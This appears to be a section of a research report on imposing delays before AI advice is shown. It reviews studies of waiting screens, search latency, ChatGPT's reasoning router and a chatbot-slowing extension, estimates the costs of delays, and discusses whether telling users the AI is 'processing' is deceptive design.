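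Some evidence suggests that the effects of a delay grow instead of fading as people get used to it. *Slow Search* (Teevan, Collins-Thompson and colleagues) describes an experiment in which Google deliberately delayed its search results by 100 to 400 milliseconds. People searched less, and the reduction grew over time and persisted after Google removed the delay. Unlike web users, though, employees usually can't leave whenever they like. Someone paid by the hour may also mind a compulsory pause less than a study participant who wants to finish and collect a fixed fee.

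### Showing people how long they have waited

Tan and Nov tested whether the display on a waiting screen changes how people feel about the wait and how well they work afterwards. Their 425 online participants answered counting questions about pictures of coloured blocks, spheres and cylinders, such as how many spheres are made of the same material as the blue cylinder. They answered 15 questions on one page, waited, then answered 15 more. Each page had a three-minute limit, and each correct answer earned $0.10.

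The wait lasted 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Some participants saw no timer, some saw a count of the seconds that had passed, and some saw a countdown. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the nine combinations.

The countdown made the wait feel shorter than having no timer did (3.70 against 4.06 on a scale from 1, very short, to 7, very long). But people with the countdown reported more frustration over the whole session than people who saw the elapsed time (30.7 against 24.1 out of 100), and they found the session less pleasant (5.33 against 5.67 out of 7). The group with no timer also rated pleasantness at 5.33. These effects are small, and the gap in frustration is about a quarter of a standard deviation.

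In written comments, 16.4% of the people who saw a countdown described stress or impatience, compared with 8.5% of those who saw the elapsed time. Tan and Nov suggest that a countdown keeps people's attention on the approaching end. But only the countdown group knew when the wait would end, so the experiment can't show whether that knowledge or the counting down caused the difference. Testing a display that counts up to a known end, such as "12 of 30 seconds", would separate the two.

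The next table shows how the answers varied with the length of the wait. The last two rows are shares of the 383 people who wrote comments.

| | 10 s | 30 s | 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the wait felt (1 to 7) | 2.69 | 3.99 | 4.74 |
| How rushed the session felt (0 to 100) | 57.7 | 58.7 | 48.7 |
| The wait had no effect | 39.5% | 31.9% | 32.6% |
| The wait broke my concentration | 1.7% | 6.7% | 7.8% |

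People noticed the longer waits, but Tan and Nov report that wait length had no significant effect on frustration. People who waited 60 seconds felt less rushed. Of the comments, 14.9% mentioned stress, anxiety or impatience, 16.7% described the wait as a welcome rest, and 25.3% said it had motivated people or helped them prepare for the next part. A pause may be more welcome after three minutes of counting against a clock than in the middle of ordinary work.

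Neither the display nor the length of the wait made a detectable difference to how many questions people got right on the second page, after adjusting for first-page scores, which happened to differ between the groups. This eases one concern about delays, that annoyed or distracted people do worse on their next task. It doesn't show whether waiting helps people think, because participants had no case to consider and no AI advice to judge.

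The wait also came at a natural break between two pages. Tan and Nov cite research showing that interruptions disrupt people less at such points than in the middle of a task. A minimum decision time holds people at the end of a case, which is close to a natural break. An advice delay comes in the middle of the case and may disrupt them more. Keeping the case on the screen should help, since people can see where they were.

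Tan and Nov also excluded 165 people who answered fewer than 80% of the questions. Many may just have run out of time, but if some gave up because the wait annoyed them, the ratings understate the frustration.

A ticking clock has another disadvantage when a delay is meant to make people think. Tan and Nov describe a standard account of time perception in which a wait feels longer the more attention people pay to time, and shorter when something else occupies them. A clock could therefore draw people's attention away from the case they are supposed to study. A designer could instead state the length of the wait once, at the start, and then show only the case, but nobody seems to have tested this.

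### Ways round a delay

People can avoid a delay. An accounts clerk could open several invoices in separate tabs so that their timers run at the same time, or paste an invoice into another AI assistant that answers at once. A clerk could also decide without waiting for the advice, which would prevent overreliance but lose the benefit of good advice. None of the delay experiments described here followed people through their ordinary work, so the evidence on how often people avoid delays is indirect.

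Of the 12 participants in Tan and Yin's study who said they had changed how they prompted, 7 had the 20-second delay. One of them tried to send fewer prompts "because I got annoyed at the response delay". Someone who avoids follow-up questions for this reason may also skip the ones that would have exposed a mistake. However, the number of logged prompts did not drop significantly at longer waits, so this wasn't a general response.

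#### Web search

The best field data come from web search, where the delays were much shorter. Teevan and colleagues analysed a week of searches on Microsoft's Bing in January 2013, comparing people who typed the same query but waited different times for the results. When the page took 1.3 to 1.5 seconds to load instead of 0.5 to 0.7, people looking for a particular website left without clicking 29% more often, and people looking for information 16% more often.

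These delays occurred naturally, so part of the effect could come from other differences, such as slow internet connections. Such differences are less likely to explain the whole effect, because deliberate delays at Google and Bing also reduced use. The increase levelled off among the slowest pages, so it would be wrong to extrapolate from a one-second delay to a 30-second one.

Teevan and colleagues also surveyed 141 Microsoft employees about a recent search that had taken more than one query. The employees had typically spent 10 minutes searching. They said they would wait 5 minutes for the search engine to give the best possible response, even though they could do other things meanwhile. For very important searches, they had typically spent 15 minutes but would wait only 3. Many said they would wait longer if they could be sure they would get exactly what they needed.

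People therefore seem to accept a wait when it brings them a better answer. Delaying advice can improve only the user's own judgment, not the advice, so users who don't think their judgment needs improving will see the delay as wasted time. The preference for searching over waiting on important questions is more encouraging, because it suggests that people want to be active when a decision matters. A delay that lets them work on the case fits that preference better than a blank screen does.

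#### Slow answers in ChatGPT

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025 with a router that sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports an unnamed source's claim that the router reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. This is weak evidence about imposed delays because it comes from one source and the models needed the time to compute their answers. The reasoning models were also expensive to run, which gave OpenAI another reason to roll back the router.

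The same article has figures on how rarely people chose slow answers for themselves. According to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the router raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Impatience may not fully explain the low starting shares, because some users may not have known about the slower models or had much access to them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes* reports that OpenAI also let users choose between modes. An employer who delays advice in its own software competes with assistants that have a fast mode.

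#### A tool that slows chatbots on purpose

Sam Lavigne, an artist and programmer in New York, has released a browser extension that makes ChatGPT and Claude appear to run very slowly. In 404 Media's *This web tool sabotages AI chatbots by making them really really slow*, he says that AI tools remove friction, "so let's add some friction back in". On the extension's page, *SLOW LLM*, he asks whether users are worried about losing skills or "outsourcing cognitive and emotional functions to autocomplete". ForkLog's *Chrome Extension Developed to Slow Down Chatbot Responses* reports that he got the idea from seeing how heavily some of his students and acquaintances relied on AI for basic tasks.

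The extension is partly a protest, and it isn't a good test of delayed advice. Lavigne wants people to rely on chatbots less, whereas a mandatory delay is meant to help people use advice better. In *Not ready to QuitGPT?*, a Tom's Guide reviewer found the experience extremely frustrating. The Firefox listing for *SLOW LLM* showed three users and no reviews, though that leaves out Chrome users. People who install such a tool on their own computers can remove it as soon as it annoys them, so it can help only those who already want to slow down.

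### What the waiting costs

A mandatory delay takes up time even if nobody minds it or avoids it. In an invented example, a clerk checks 120 invoices a day with an AI that is wrong about 12 of them, and the firm makes the clerk wait 30 seconds on each invoice. The waits add up to one hour a day, which costs the firm $30.

| | Without the delay | With the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts followed, out of 12 | 6 | 3 |
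| Right verdicts rejected, out of 108 | 5 | 6 |
| Total mistakes | 11 | 9 |
| Time spent waiting | 0 | 1 hour |

The firm pays $30 to prevent two mistakes, so the delay is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than $15 on average. It makes sense for a firm that would lose thousands on a forged invoice, but not for one that would lose only a few dollars.

Whether the delay is worth its cost depends mostly on how many mistakes it prevents, which experiments have not measured well. In the meal experiment, the forcing designs raised overall accuracy on the first choice by about one percentage point. On 120 cases, that is about one more correct decision, and the true figure could easily be zero or negative. If the delay prevented one mistake, the firm would break even at $30 per mistake, but if it prevented none, the firm would lose money however much a mistake costs.

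The time lost may be less than an hour a day. A clerk who would have studied each invoice for 20 seconds before looking at the verdict loses only 10 seconds per invoice, or 20 minutes a day. A clerk who starts reading only when the verdict appears loses the full hour. So the delay takes the least time from careful clerks, but it also helps them least, because they were already thinking before they looked at the verdict.

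Other drawbacks are harder to measure. If some clerks turn to an outside chatbot, the firm loses whatever advantage its own system had. In emergencies, a delay may harm a patient, which is why Tan and Yin warn against even small artificial waits in time-critical settings such as healthcare.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. In the invented example, suppose the 24 invoices the AI is least sure about include 8 of its 12 mistakes. If the delay works as well on each of these invoices as before, the clerk follows two fewer wrong verdicts and rejects almost no additional correct ones. The waiting takes 12 minutes and costs $6, or about $3 for each mistake prevented, compared with $15 when every invoice has a delay.

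That saving is possible only if the AI's confidence predicts its mistakes well. Selective delays may also make people distrust advice that arrives without a delay, as seems to have happened when Rastogi and colleagues gave people extra time only on cases where the AI had low confidence.

### Telling people why they are waiting

The "AI is processing the image" message in the 2021 meal experiment was untrue, because the researchers had prepared the suggestions in a table and chosen the length of the wait. Tan and Nov likewise told participants that the system was processing their responses, so that the pause would seem ordinary. Tan and Yin gave no reason for the wait, then explained the study's purpose at the end and let participants withdraw their data.

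Researchers can justify some concealment, because people who know what an experiment is testing may behave differently, and the concealment ends with the session. A company that puts the same message in a product misinforms its users every day about how the software works. Tan and Yin cite a taxonomy of deceptive designs that calls this performative deliberation, a pretence of careful thought. They worry that it may mislead beginners more easily than experts.

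Designers sometimes deceive users for the users' own good. Tan and Yin argue that whether this is acceptable depends partly on whether a truthful alternative exists. For a mandatory delay, designers could truthfully display, "The recommendation will appear in 30 seconds. Please decide what you think first."

The best argument for falsely telling people that the computer is busy is that they may resent a wait more if they know someone chose to impose it. They may also feel entitled to ignore a rule that exists only for their own good. In the reasoning experiment by Isler and colleagues, many people answered before their 20 seconds were up. A timer that locks the screen would prevent early answers but not resentment.

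However, an unexplained or falsely explained wait has its own problems. Some of Tan and Nov's participants wondered whether the page had stopped working, most often when the wait was long and had no timer. A clerk who notices that the system takes exactly 30 seconds over every invoice, however simple, will probably guess that the wait is artificial, and may then doubt the system's other messages, including a genuine warning that it is unsure of a verdict.

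Lavigne's extension raises the same problem when someone installs it for another person. His page suggests putting it on "the computer of a loved one", and 404 Media describes a version that slows chatbots for everyone on a home, school or company network. People who don't know the delay is deliberate would probably blame the chatbot or the connection. They might use the chatbot less, but nothing would prompt them to think harder about its answers.

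An experiment could compare the two messages by making everyone wait 30 seconds for the same advice, with half seeing the processing message and half seeing a message stating the delay's purpose. Participants would need to work through enough cases for annoyance to build up. The researchers would record frustration, how often people left the page, and how often they followed right and wrong advice. If people who knew the purpose were no more frustrated and judged the advice at least as well, designers would have no reason to use the false message.

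Stating the purpose also makes it easier to let people shorten the wait. But a skip button would appeal most to people who accept advice without checking it. A designer could instead show the advice as soon as the person enters an answer, or after 30 seconds if they haven't. Quick, careful people would then lose little time. Others could enter a careless answer to get past the timer, but the firm could check the recorded answers for this.
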